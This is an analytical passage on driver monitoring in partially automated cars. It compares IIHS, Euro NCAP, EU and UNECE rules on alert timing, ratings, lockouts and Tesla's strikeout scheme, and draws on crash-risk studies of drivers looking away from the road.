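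A third kind needs no special device, since a driver can hold a phone close to the line of sight, as investigators suspected in the Ford crash in Philadelphia. Euro NCAP now has a category for "advanced" phone use, worth up to 2.5 points, which includes phones held at the upper part of the wheel and in front of the instrument cluster, but not phones held in the centre of the driver's view through the windscreen. Gaze tracking alone cannot detect phone use in that position, because the driver's eyes point the same way whether they are reading the phone or watching the road beyond it. The car would have to detect the phone itself or the hand holding it.

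Ending the assistance can also be dangerous. In its first ratings, IIHS criticised a Nissan system and a BMW system that switched off without an alert when the driver disabled a key safety feature, because the driver might not realise that they had to take over. The danger is greater if the driver has fallen asleep with a cap over their eyes. If the car meets a ten-second deadline by simply ceasing to steer, nobody is in control. For drivers who ignore its alerts, the IIHS protocol requires the car to keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over, and the same principle suits a blocked camera. The car should warn the driver at once, keep assisting while it waits for a response, and bring itself to a controlled stop if none comes.

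The system's messages should not accuse the driver of blocking the camera on purpose. The camera cannot distinguish a sun hat from a deliberate attempt to hide, and the immediate risk is the same. Withholding assistance until the view is clear deals with both cases, though a driver in a hat loses a convenience until they take it off. A penalty that continues after the view is clear needs better evidence of intent.

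### Scoring the worst of three trials

IIHS runs nearly all of its tests three times, resets the car between most of the runs and counts the worst result, which is much stricter than averaging them. A monitor that misses one lapse in five would score 80% on average but would pass all three trials only about half the time. One that misses one in 20 would pass all three 86% of the time, so three trials usually won't expose rare failures. The tests also reveal little about differences between people, because IIHS sets no range of ages, skin types or eyelid openings for its test drivers. It tests in dry daylight and bars sunglasses when it tests eye tracking. A maker that wants to cover both faces and behaviour that are hard to monitor needs both sets of tests.

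For driver monitoring, IIHS gives a good rating to a system that can detect lowered eyes, a lowered head and hands off the wheel. Detecting two of the three earns an acceptable rating, detecting one earns a marginal rating, and detecting none earns a poor rating. A car gets no credit for tracking the eyes or head unless it also passes both covered-camera tests and at least one of the hidden-face tests. This condition is sensible because drivers could otherwise disable a good eye tracker by covering the lens.

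IIHS then adds up demerits from seven categories. A total of up to 9 is good overall, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor. Applying its scale to three of the published ratings gives these totals:

| Category | Lexus Teammate | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Attention reminders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency procedures | 5 | 0 | 15 |
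| Automatic lane changes | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Restarting after a stop | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sharing the steering | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety features | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 21 (acceptable) | 46 (marginal) | 73 (poor) |

A system's overall IIHS rating can differ from the quality of its driver monitoring. In March 2024, Lexus Teammate was the only one of 14 systems rated acceptable overall, but Ford's two systems had the best monitoring. IIHS found that they alerted at once when something covered the lens or the driver's face. They were among the 11 systems rated poor overall, mainly because of the safety-features category, which concerns whether the assistance works with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking switched off.

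None of the 14 systems rated good for driver monitoring. Even Ford's missed the top rating, because it failed to detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else. If the driver in Philadelphia was holding a phone, her crash exposed the same weakness. Eight systems rated poor, and a Mercedes-Benz with no driver camera did better than those eight because it could at least detect hands off the wheel.

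Adding demerits treats each safeguard as if it worked separately, although the other safeguards depend on driver monitoring. Poor monitoring adds 30 demerits, which keeps a car from rating better than marginal, but Super Cruise could still be rated marginal with poor monitoring. Euro NCAP takes the lower of two scores, one for assistance and one for keeping the driver engaged. A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, which fits NHTSA's view that more capable automation needs stronger checks on the driver. But monitoring accounts for only 25 of the 100 engagement points, so a car that earned none of those 25 could still collect 75 for such things as a name that doesn't overstate the system's abilities, clear displays and cooperative steering.

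IIHS expected makers to improve quickly after March 2024, but it doesn't seem to have published any new safeguard ratings to show whether they did. In January 2026 it still listed only the original 14 systems, and none of its news items from mid-May to late October 2026 announced more. The safeguards, including driver monitoring, don't count towards its main award either. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the redesigned Tesla Model Y earned the top award for its crash protection, headlights and collision avoidance.

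### Looking at the road without attending to it

Even a perfect eye tracker would show only where the driver is looking. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a Volvo test-track study by Victor and colleagues, examined what happens when a driver is looking in the right place. Across three experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag directly ahead that the driver had to intervene to avoid.

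Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently expecting the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues concluded that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, not just on looking at the threat or holding the wheel.

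The 28% crash rate applies to this test, not to ordinary roads. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. People on a test track may also trust the researchers to keep them safe, and a sudden failure after half an hour of flawless driving is an especially hard test. But the drivers passed every check that a hand sensor or an eye tracker could have made.

The follow-up work comes largely from the same group, so it is weaker support than an independent replication. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) tested whether the behaviour of 54 of the same participants over the whole drive could predict who would crash, and linked three earlier patterns to crashing. If that held up with new drivers, a car might be able to identify some people who are looking without attending. But an algorithm fitted to 54 people can easily pick up quirks specific to them.

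In related experiments, a more automated car asked drivers to take over before the same event, and nobody crashed. Some of the supervising drivers had crashed despite seeing the object, but the request made clear to every driver that the car would not handle it. A partially automated car can make such a request only when it detects that a hazard is beyond its ability. For other hazards, drivers have to realise without a prompt that the car will not brake, and no sensor now in use measures whether they have realised this.

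## Setting alert timing that careful drivers will tolerate

When a sensor detects that a driver has looked away, the car can alert them at once or wait to see whether they look back. How long it should wait depends on how quickly the danger grows during a glance and how many alerts people will accept before they start to ignore the alerts or switch the system off.

### How danger grows during a glance

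The most useful figures come from manual driving. In *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration*, Han, Guo and Klauer (2023) used video from an American study of everyday driving. They compared the moments around the start of each crash with samples of uneventful driving, and measured the longest single glance away from the road within a six-second window. Looking at a mirror or the instrument cluster counted as looking at the road. On roads other than motorways and similar highways without traffic signals, the odds of a crash were 7.2 times as high when the longest glance lasted two to three seconds, and 18.7 times as high when it lasted three to four, as when it lasted less than two.

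The total time spent looking away was a weaker predictor. For the same two bands, the odds were only 3.9 and 4.9 times as high, presumably because a total of three seconds can be three short glances with a look at the road after each. *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road*, which compared 24 algorithms for predicting crashes from glances, also found that the length of the current glance predicted risk better than the history of earlier ones. A timer that starts when the driver looks away is therefore a sensible but incomplete basis for an alert.

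People use partial automation mostly on motorways, where there is much less evidence. Glances of more than two seconds occurred in about 1% of uneventful samples on both motorways and ordinary roads, but in 10.9% of crashes on ordinary roads and only 3.2% of crashes on motorways. When Han and colleagues added near-crashes to enlarge the sample, they found no extra risk from motorway glances of three to four seconds, probably because there were so few. A long glance at 70 miles an hour is surely dangerous, but we can't tell from these data how steeply the danger rises as glances get longer.

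The figures for junctions matter more to makers whose systems also handle city streets. Glancing away for two to three seconds while turning at a junction multiplied the odds of a crash by about 23. This estimate is rough because few drivers looked away for that long while turning.

With partial automation on, the car keeps steering while the driver looks away, which should make a short glance less dangerous than in manual driving. But a driver who has been supervising passively may need longer to react. A six-second window is also too short to measure lapses of ten seconds or more, the lapses that distinguish the least vigilant drivers.

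Han and colleagues also calculated how often a timer would have sounded during uneventful driving on ordinary roads. On average, drivers would have had an alert every 3 minutes with a limit of 2 seconds, every 11 minutes with 2.7 seconds, and every 35 minutes with 3.5 seconds. Raising the limit from 2 to 3.5 seconds therefore removes about nine alerts in ten. The researchers treat these alerts as an estimate of the false-alarm rate because nothing went wrong, but many of the drivers were looking at a phone, and alerting them would have been correct even if they thought it needless.

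### The deadlines compared

Regulators and rating programmes have set very different limits on the wait before an alert. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out a distraction warning for cars with or without partial automation. Auto24's *Радикальные изменения от ЕС* (2026) reports that the European Union has required one in every new car since July 2026. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a proposal for an international version in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

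The table gives the maximum time each rule allows between the start of a lapse and the car's response, and how far a car travels in that time at 70 miles an hour (about 31 metres a second). The UN limits come from Regulation 171 as first published in 2024, and the IIHS limits are those for a good rating.

| Rule | What the driver is doing | Latest response | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
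| European Commission | Looking down, at 50 km/h or more | Warning at 3.5 s | 110 m |
| Euro NCAP | Taking one long glance away | Warning at 3 to 4 s | 94 to 125 m |
| Euro NCAP | Glancing away repeatedly | Warning after 10 s away within 30 s | 313 m with eyes off the road |
| UNECE | Looking away | Request to look at the road at 5 s | 156 m |
| UNECE | Still looking away | Stronger request, with sound or vibration, at 8 s | 250 m |
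| UNECE | Still looking away | Instruction to take control at 13 s | 407 m |
| UNECE | Still looking away | Car begins to stop itself at 18 s | 563 m |
| IIHS | Head down, hands holding an object | Alert in two modes at 10 s | 313 m |
| IIHS | The same | Third mode, or slowdown, at 20 s | 626 m |
| IIHS | The same | Slowdown at 35 s | 1,095 m |

The UN regulation sets a shorter deadline than IIHS at every stage, so a car built to the UN limits should meet all three IIHS deadlines with time to spare. For an acceptable rating, IIHS allows even more time, with 15 seconds for the first two modes of alert (ways of reaching the driver, such as sight, sound or touch) and 30 seconds for the next step.

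The UN regulation gives drivers more time when only their hands are off the task. The system must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver isn't looking away, and it must add sound or vibration within another 10. The 2020 Tesla Model 3's silent first phase would have been too long, since it lasted 13 seconds on average when drivers let it run. Older European rules let a driver go a full minute without holding the wheel before the system switched itself off, as Mütze points out, and a car at 70 miles an hour travels nearly 1.9 kilometres in that time.

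### Which lapses each deadline catches

Suppose a driver would look at a phone for 12 seconds without an alert, but looks up one second after any alert. Suppose also that the risk of a lapse grows with the square of its length, as it roughly does when hazards leave drivers varying amounts of time to react. An alert at 3.5 seconds then cuts the risk of that lapse by 86%, an alert at 5 seconds by 75%, and an alert at 10 seconds by 16%. If the driver would have looked away for just six seconds, the 3.5-second alert cuts the risk by 44% and the later alerts don't reduce it.

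The choice between 3.5 and 5 seconds therefore matters most for moderate lapses, which fairly careful drivers also have. For the long lapses of the least vigilant drivers, either setting works well as long as the driver responds. Ten seconds is too late for a first alert by almost any standard. Of the 109 Autopilot crashes that federal investigators could time, only 19 involved a hazard that had been visible for ten seconds or more.

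Mütze wanted the UN limit to be 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, rather than five. He describes the reasoning behind the five-second limit as a simplification of the EU rule, which allows 3.5 seconds normally and up to 1.5 more in difficult conditions. The UN drafters allowed the full five seconds in all conditions. His case for 3.5 seconds is good, but his case for two is weaker because a driver who got an alert every three minutes would have a strong motive to stop using the system.

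The UN regulation's 5-second limit may well catch more distraction than the EU's 3.5-second limit, because it applies to more of the places a driver might look. The EU rule requires the timer to run only while the driver looks more than about 30 degrees below eye level, so a carmaker can leave out glances at a phone or touchscreen mounted high on the dashboard. The UN regulation counts any look away from the areas relevant to driving, and it doesn't accept the dashboard as one of them.

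Drivers can also avoid an alert by looking up before the timer runs out. In the five seconds before the fatal Ford crash in San Antonio, the driver's longest glance at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, which is within every single-glance limit in the table. But he had looked away for at least 14 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so Euro NCAP's cumulative limit would have classed him as distracted. The UN regulation requires makers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose how. In some situations, it lets a car treat a driver as attentive again after a look of 0.2 seconds, and all three of his looks at the road were at least that long. A cumulative limit also restrains drivers who have learned the alert interval and look up just in time.

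Sleeping drivers may not respond to any alert, so for them the deadline for the car to intervene matters more than the deadline for the first alert. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that treat a driver as unresponsive after six seconds with closed eyes and then begin an emergency manoeuvre within five seconds of a special warning. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels at most 344 metres in those 11 seconds, compared with the 1,095 metres that IIHS allows before a slowdown.

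Annoyance limits how early the first alert can come. A maker can still start the slowdown sooner after that alert with little effect on careful drivers, because they seldom ignore an alert long enough to reach it. In the month-long Tesla study, drivers ended nearly all alerts during the first phase.

### Why one setting seems useless to one driver and apt to another

A hypothetical monitor checks the driver 10,000 times over several drives. It gives an alert at 95% of the checks where the driver is disengaged and, wrongly, at 5% of the checks where the driver is attentive. Two people drive the same car with the same settings, but one is disengaged at 1% of the checks and the other at 20%.

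| | Careful driver | Careless driver |
|---|---|---|
| Checks when disengaged | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 1,900 |
| False alerts | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 16% | 83% |

The share of alerts that are correct is sd / (sd + f(1 − d)), where d is the share of time the driver is disengaged, s is the detector's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate.

Both drivers get a similar number of false alerts, though the careful driver gets slightly more because she is attentive more often. The careless driver also gets enough correct alerts to learn that they are usually right. Only one in six of the careful driver's alerts is correct, so she learns to expect false ones and may react slowly when an alert is right.

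If the maker asks its customers whether the alerts are useful, careful and inattentive drivers will give opposite answers about the same software, and both will be describing their own experience accurately. Most customers are probably closer to the careful driver. If the maker loosens the settings to satisfy them, it also loosens them for the inattentive driver, whose alerts were usually right.

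Higher sensitivity would hardly help the careful driver. Even if the monitor caught every lapse, only 17% of her alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 49%, but the rate would have to fall to 0.2% for her alerts to be as reliable as the careless driver's. The EU rule requires makers to minimise false positives but sets no numerical limit.

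The same arithmetic explains why a longer wait makes a monitor seem more accurate. If the car alerts only after two readings of inattention in a row, and the errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.25%. About 78% of the careful driver's alerts are then correct, and the monitor still catches 90% of the lapses that last through both readings. But sensor errors are often not independent. If a low sun or the brim of a hat causes a false reading now, it will probably cause another a second later, so the wait delays the correct alerts without removing many false ones.

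### What drivers do about alerts they dislike

Some drivers readily accept monitoring. *IIHS's Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* describes a survey of nearly 3,500 people whose cars monitor them even during manual driving. 87% said they kept the system on every time or most times they drove, and 70% wanted it in their next car. The few who had turned it off in their settings complained that the alerts were annoying and too frequent.

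British drivers seem less patient. *Which?'s Is technology ruining new cars* reports the consumer organisation's January 2025 survey of 1,584 car owners, in which about 32% said they turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring at least some of the time. A driver who turns the monitor off on one trip in ten would count as a regular user in the Subaru survey and as someone who switches it off in the Which? survey, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Subaru's alerts may also be better than most.

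It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the alerts themselves. In the same survey, Which? found that 34% turned off emergency braking, a feature that ought to intervene rarely. Some people may distrust driver aids. According to *Collision Repair Mag's Safety Switch*, 20% of Australian drivers in a Monash University survey had turned off safety features. Of those, 41% said they didn't trust the technology to work correctly, and nearly half said it made them anxious or distracted.

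Professional drivers are no more tolerant. Trans.info reports that 59% of lorry drivers in a German survey said they switched off assistance systems at least sometimes, and 19% did so frequently. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* reports that 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying. It describes this as alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to alarms that come too often. Nearly a third of the drivers had received no briefing on the systems, so some of the irritation may come from not knowing what a warning means.

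A survey of opinions can't measure how many warnings drivers ignore. In the Tesla study, which recorded responses, drivers nearly always reacted, though often with just enough of a nudge to clear the icon. For driver monitoring, there is much better evidence that drivers are annoyed than that annoyed drivers stop responding.

Most of these surveys also concern features that people can switch off separately. For instance, a driver can turn off the EU distraction warning, though it comes back on the next time the car starts. Partial automation gives drivers less choice, because the UN regulation lets the system operate only while it can monitor them. Someone who wants no reminders has to give up the assistance or deceive the monitor, and the surveys don't show how many people would do either.

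Drivers often ask for a sensitivity setting. Nearly half of those who disliked distraction or drowsiness monitoring complained that they couldn't adjust it, according to AutoPacific research quoted in *The Autopian's Study shows drivers want their cars to stop nagging them*. A slider would please careful drivers and do them little harm, but it would also let the least vigilant drivers, who have the most to gain from monitoring, choose the loosest setting. Euro NCAP gives no monitoring points to a car whose driver can adjust the sensitivity by hand. Manufacturers can still reduce the sensitivity for everyone, as Mitsubishi did in 2024 with a software update for its Triton pickup, according to *CarExpert's Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows*.

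Makers can also lose Euro NCAP points for intrusive alerts. Euro NCAP can withhold a feature's points, or withdraw points it has already given, if its road tests reveal serious problems with driver acceptance. The procedure doesn't define "serious", so makers have no numerical limit to design to.

McNamara's *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (2026) reports that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP promised in November 2026 to improve irritating driver aids. The organisation also intends to rank cars by how much nuisance their alerts cause, according to icar's *לא רק אתם שונאים את הצפצופים* (2026). A nuisance score would be valuable if buyers saw it beside a detection score, because on its own it would favour a monitor that never sounded an alert.

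### Fewer alerts without longer waits

Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, told Which? that intervening sooner makes a car "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive", CarExpert reports. He is right for a given sensor and kind of alert, but a carmaker can change both.

An early alert can be gentler than a later one. A short vibration in the seat can alert a driver who is looking at a phone, without the passengers noticing. A silent icon is gentler still, but a driver who isn't looking at the display won't see it. The UN regulation accepts a purely visual request to look at the road only if the car can make sure that the driver has seen it. The EU rule requires sound or vibration along with the visual warning, and allows a stronger warning if the driver keeps looking away.

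The car can also prepare for danger without alerting the driver. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that bring forward their crash warning or emergency braking by at least 0.2 seconds when the driver is looking away. The change must take effect within a second of the driver's eyes leaving the road. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 6 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the car brakes hard, those 6 metres could let it stop just short of an obstacle it would otherwise hit at roughly 22 miles an hour. A careful driver who glances away on an empty road does not notice the change.

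However, Euro NCAP allows too much in return. If a car has this kind of intervention, the maker may suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. That suits a driver who lapses once an hour, but one who lapses 20 times would get only one warning. Earlier braking helps with some hazards, but it doesn't bring the driver's attention back to the road. The UN regulation contains no such exemption for partial automation.

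Makers can cut alerts further by concentrating them where a lapse is most dangerous. When assistance is on, Euro NCAP lets a maker extend a 3-second limit to 4.5 seconds in easy conditions. The limit must depend on the situation, such as whether pedestrians or cyclists are present, the car is set to exceed the speed limit, or it is within three seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. The manual-driving limit must still apply in at least one of the demanding situations. Some alerts come later as a result, but the findings on glances support this approach, since Han and colleagues also recommend shorter timers on ordinary roads and at junctions than on motorways.

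The EU distraction rule does the reverse, allowing six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h instead of the 3.5 it allows at higher speeds. A driver who slows from 51 to 49 km/h can therefore look down for two and a half seconds longer before an alert. Drivers travel at 20 to 50 km/h on residential streets, where Mütze notes that children and cyclists are likely to be about, which makes them the wrong place to reduce alerts.

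Poor dashboard design causes some alerts. The Autopian criticizes the Volvo EX30 for putting nearly everything on its touchscreen, so a driver who turns off a heated seat is likely to set off the attention warning. The alert is correct, because the driver's eyes are off the road, but a physical button would have made it unnecessary. Euro NCAP now gives up to five points for controls that drivers can use with little or no looking. It gives no points for warning a driver who is checking a mirror, so carmakers have no reason to add such alerts.

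Finally, a car can encourage drivers to keep steering. Many systems switch off lane-centring when the driver turns the wheel, perhaps to give a lorry more room, and the driver must then switch it back on. Others let the driver adjust the car's position within the lane without switching off. *IIHS's Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged (2024)* describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of both kinds. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, whereas General Motors' and Tesla's stop lane-centring.

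The participants watched videos of motorway driving and said what they would do. In one, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would leave both hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving. Yet most people in both groups believed their car shared the steering, so the difference probably didn't come from what they knew about the design. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become reluctant to steer when they have to reactivate the system each time they do.

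These are statements about videos, not observations of driving, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways. But each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Both rating programmes reward shared steering. IIHS tests whether the system keeps helping while the driver holds the car close to one side of the lane for five seconds, and Euro NCAP also measures how hard the driver has to turn the wheel. Shared steering is an attractive safeguard because it is silent and does not inconvenience careful drivers. But when the video showed an empty road on a clear day, the two groups were about equally willing to take their hands off the wheel. Shared steering may make drivers more ready to act once they notice a problem, but a driver looking at a phone still needs an alert to notice it.

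## Deciding who may use the feature, and when to withdraw it

An alert does not help a driver who sleeps through it or ignores it. The maker can also refuse to switch the feature on, limit the roads where it works, or withdraw it. The table lists these measures from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Least vigilant drivers it reaches | Careful drivers it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions at switch-on, such as a fastened seat belt | All kinds, by making a crash less likely or less severe | Almost none, unless a sensor fails |
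| Limits by road type | All kinds, on the excluded roads | People who live far from an approved road |
| Tutorial or test | Those who misunderstand the system | People who struggle with the language or the format |
| Lockout for the drive | Those who ignore alerts | Attentive people whom the monitor misreads |
| Suspension for days | The habitually inattentive | Others who share the car |
| Permanent removal | Those who deliberately defeat the monitor | Later owners of the car, and anyone wrongly accused |

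None of these measures works well against drowsiness, since a tired driver passes every check when turning the feature on and is locked out only after failing to respond.

### Conditions at switch-on and limits by road

IIHS gives more weight to the conditions for starting the assistance than to any other safeguard. In one test, an unbelted driver tries to start the assistance at least three times in ten seconds, and it must stay off. If the driver unbuckles later, attention reminders must begin immediately. Automatic emergency braking must also be on. If it is off, the car can refuse to start the assistance or turn the braking back on. The second option is better because it excludes nobody.

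Ford's BlueCruise passed fewer than four of the six tests in this category, and the resulting 50 demerits were enough to make its overall rating poor. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn emergency braking off. Requiring it to be on would probably not have prevented either of the fatal Ford crashes, though, because the board judged that Ford's emergency braking at the time likely could not handle approaching a stationary car at motorway speed in the dark.

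Limiting the feature to certain types of road reduces how far careless people drive with it on, without the need to identify them. These limits are most valuable where a lapse is most dangerous, such as at junctions. Ford's BlueCruise takes a milder approach, allowing hands-free driving only on mapped motorways but still assisting drivers elsewhere if their hands are on the wheel. People who live far from a mapped road therefore lose some convenience but not the whole feature. Tesla's manual describes Autosteer as intended for multi-lane roads with clear markings, but this restricts only drivers who read the manual and comply.

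### Entry tests

Stumpf reports in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* that Dutch owners must pass a two-question quiz before they first use Full Self-Driving (Supervised). They have to pick the image in which the system is active and answer whether the driver is responsible for safe operation while it is on. According to Tesla's manual, anyone who gets an answer wrong just takes the quiz again.

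Such a quiz excludes almost nobody, and it may correct a dangerous belief that the car drives itself. But drivers take it before they have formed any habits that need correcting. The volunteers in the month-long Tesla study had an hour and a half of training, far more than a video and two questions, and still took their hands off the wheel more as the weeks went by. It is more useful to ask how drivers behave over time than whether they can pass a quiz on the first day. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked the Dutch authority how it had assessed overreliance and misuse over days, weeks and months of use.

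A maker could make the same quiz more useful by repeating it after a lockout and adding a question about what happens to drivers who ignore warnings. A lockout can't deter drivers who don't know about it, and Mueller and colleagues cite survey research in which many owners misunderstood lockouts, including owners whose own cars had them.

Tesla once had a much harder entry test. In October 2021 it expanded the trial of its city-street system to about 1,000 owners with a perfect Safety Score of 100 (John, 2021, *Tesla will kick owners out of FSD beta program after strikeouts*). Tesla based this score mostly on manual driving, such as how hard owners braked and how closely they followed other cars. A perfect score showed that an owner could drive smoothly while Tesla was watching, but it was weak evidence of whether the same person would stay alert with nothing to do. Requiring one also shut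 out many good drivers, including anyone who had braked hard for a good reason. Tesla's current manual doesn't list a score among the requirements.

### Lockouts, strikes and suspensions

IIHS wants the feature locked out after the first emergency slowdown until the driver restarts the car. UN Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a lockout only if the driver's disengagement has made the car begin an emergency stop more than once in the same drive. A driver who slept through every alert could therefore wake up after the first stop and switch the feature back on. Letting the car begin an emergency stop is much stronger evidence of danger than missing a reminder, and it is hard to see why a lockout should require this to happen twice.

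To earn a good rating from IIHS on emergency procedures, a system must slow the car, place an emergency call and lock the driver out of the feature. Judging by their ratings in March 2024, General Motors' Super Cruise did all three, Tesla's Autopilot did two and Ford's BlueCruise did one. IIHS relies on manufacturers to confirm the call and the lockout, and a system can be rated acceptable without a lockout.

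Neither IIHS nor the UN regulation requires a penalty that lasts beyond the drive, so a driver can clear a lockout by pulling over and restarting the car. Tesla's strikeout scheme closes this gap by counting lockouts across trips. The one-week suspension covers both Autosteer and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and comes after five strikeouts, or three in cars without a cabin camera, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025).

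Tesla has made the scheme milder over the years. It first removed offenders from the trial, and later suspended them for about two weeks after five strikeouts, as InsideEVs reported. By May 2024 the suspension had fallen to about a week, and Tesla forgave one strikeout for every seven days without another, according to release notes reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.4* (2024). In September 2025 Tesla cut the wait for forgiveness to three and a half days.

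That last change lets a driver have a lockout every four days, or about 91 a year, without ever reaching a suspension. Under the seven-day rule, a driver could have one only every eight days, or about 46 a year. The timer also counts days rather than miles, so a strikeout disappears just as fast if the car stays in the garage as if the owner drives attentively.

The rule still catches extreme cases. If the driver with 12 lockouts in the Tesla study had behaved the same way under today's five-strike rule, they would have been suspended in the first or second week, depending on how the lockouts were spaced. The other three drivers with lockouts would have kept their access.

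### Keeping the car under control during a lockout

If a car stopped steering the moment it imposed a lockout, it could leave its lane in less than two seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of the road drifts sideways by about 55 centimetres a second, and a typical American motorway lane leaves about 90 centimetres to spare on each side.

IIHS therefore specifies that the car must begin to slow down while it continues to steer. The car may end its assistance and refuse to switch it back on only after the driver takes over. If the driver never does, the car must keep slowing to a stop or to no more than 10 miles an hour. The UN regulation requires a safe stop. On motorways, cars that can change lanes with assistance must also be able to do so during the emergency, moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder where possible and safe.

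The car also has to judge correctly whether the driver has taken over. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence, because a sleeping person's hand can rest there. Under the UN regulation, a hand on the wheel is enough to satisfy an early request, but the last alert requires the driver to take unassisted control. A careful manufacturer would also have the car check that the driver's eyes are open and on the road before it ends steering assistance.

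Tesla's manual is less clear about the order of the lockout and the emergency stop. It mentions the lockout first. The car presumably keeps steering while it slows, but the manual doesn't say so.

After a lockout or suspension, the driver should lose the convenience features but keep the emergency protection. Tesla leaves its active safety features on during a suspension. It also leaves cruise control available, which is more doubtful for someone who has just ignored several alarms. However, a driver who has to steer at least has a reason to look at the road.

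### Whether lockouts change behaviour

A lockout may prevent little harm while it is in force, as the invented fleet showed, so the case for lockouts depends largely on whether they make drivers more careful later.

Mueller and colleagues call the slowdown and lockout effective deterrents. Lockouts became less frequent during their study, and the driver with the most lockouts came to respond faster to the alerts. The researchers acknowledge, however, that most of the lockout data came from one person.

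The study's own counts suggest another explanation. Lockouts became rarer because escalated alerts became rarer overall. About a quarter of escalated alerts ended in a lockout in each of the first three weeks (nine of 38, four of 17 and two of eight), whereas one might expect a falling share if the drivers had mainly learned to fear the lockout. In the last week it was one of nine, too few to show a change. The lockouts may have taught drivers to respond sooner, but so may the tones or practice with the car. With four locked-out drivers and no comparison group, the study cannot separate these causes.

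There is some indirect support for deterrence. A deterrent has to be unpleasant, and Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts far more unpleasant.

Nobody seems to have published a fleet trial that compares drivers under different lockout rules. Tesla could run one with only a software update, giving randomly chosen cars a limit of three strikeouts and leaving the others at five. The drivers in the study had about 1.3 lockouts per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on. At that rate, 10,000 cars that each covered 650 miles in the first month would produce more than 8,000 lockouts.

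Such a trial should judge success by how long drivers spend looking away, which the cabin camera can measure, rather than by lockouts, which drivers can learn to avoid. It should also count crashes during manual driving, to capture any harm done by people who had lost the feature. Even without a trial, Tesla could publish the number of strikeouts per mile before and after September 2025, so that outsiders could at least see whether lapses increased after the rule became milder.

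### Older and impaired drivers

The dispute over Tesla's advertising to older people is about whether the drivers who would gain most from the feature are fit to supervise it. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying the system in March 2026, with the message that it "can give you back your freedom". Elon Musk has written that the system "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Angel Reyes, a personal injury lawyer in Texas, objects that the system needs a capable supervisor but is being sold to people who can't drive safely without it.

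Musk and Reyes could both be right, because the answer depends on what the older person would otherwise do. Someone who is going to drive anyway may well be safer with the system, but if she would otherwise have given up driving, every mile she drives with it adds risk to other people. Many drivers will be somewhere in between. If the system cut a driver's crash rate per mile by a quarter, her total risk would still rise if her mileage grew by more than a third. That rise doesn't settle the matter, because the extra trips are worth a great deal to a person who can visit her grandchildren again. Tesla, however, advertises only the benefit.

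City streets are also a particular concern, because a supervisor is least useful if she tends to make mistakes in the same places as the system. Besides the crashes at traffic signals, the University of Iowa researchers found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault in crashes involving right turns. NHTSA is investigating reports that Teslas ran red lights with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on. It initially identified six such crashes, four of which caused injuries, though that count doesn't show how common they are.

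An age limit would be a poor remedy because it would exclude many 80-year-olds who supervise well and admit 50-year-olds with failing eyesight. A maker could instead test the abilities that supervision requires. While parked, the car could show the driver short clips of traffic and measure how quickly he or she spots a hazard and presses the brake. Drivers of every age would take the same test, and the maker could repeat it each year. People who did badly could keep the feature on motorways, where there are no traffic signals, and lose it in towns. The 93-year-old in Tesla's video might then still be able to use it for long trips to her family, but not for errands. None of the schemes described here includes such a test, and before excluding anyone, a maker would have to show that the results predict how well people supervise on the road.

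Drunk drivers call for a different approach, because one who can't switch on the assistance may drive home without it. That could be worse, so a check for impairment should control whether the car moves. After the Ford crash in Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired, the NTSB found that NHTSA had missed a legal deadline to require technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger vehicles, and that the delay exposes the public to danger. If the car detects impairment only once it is moving, it should keep assisting and bring itself to a safe stop, as it would for a driver who had fallen asleep.

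### Shared cars, mistaken strikes and appeals

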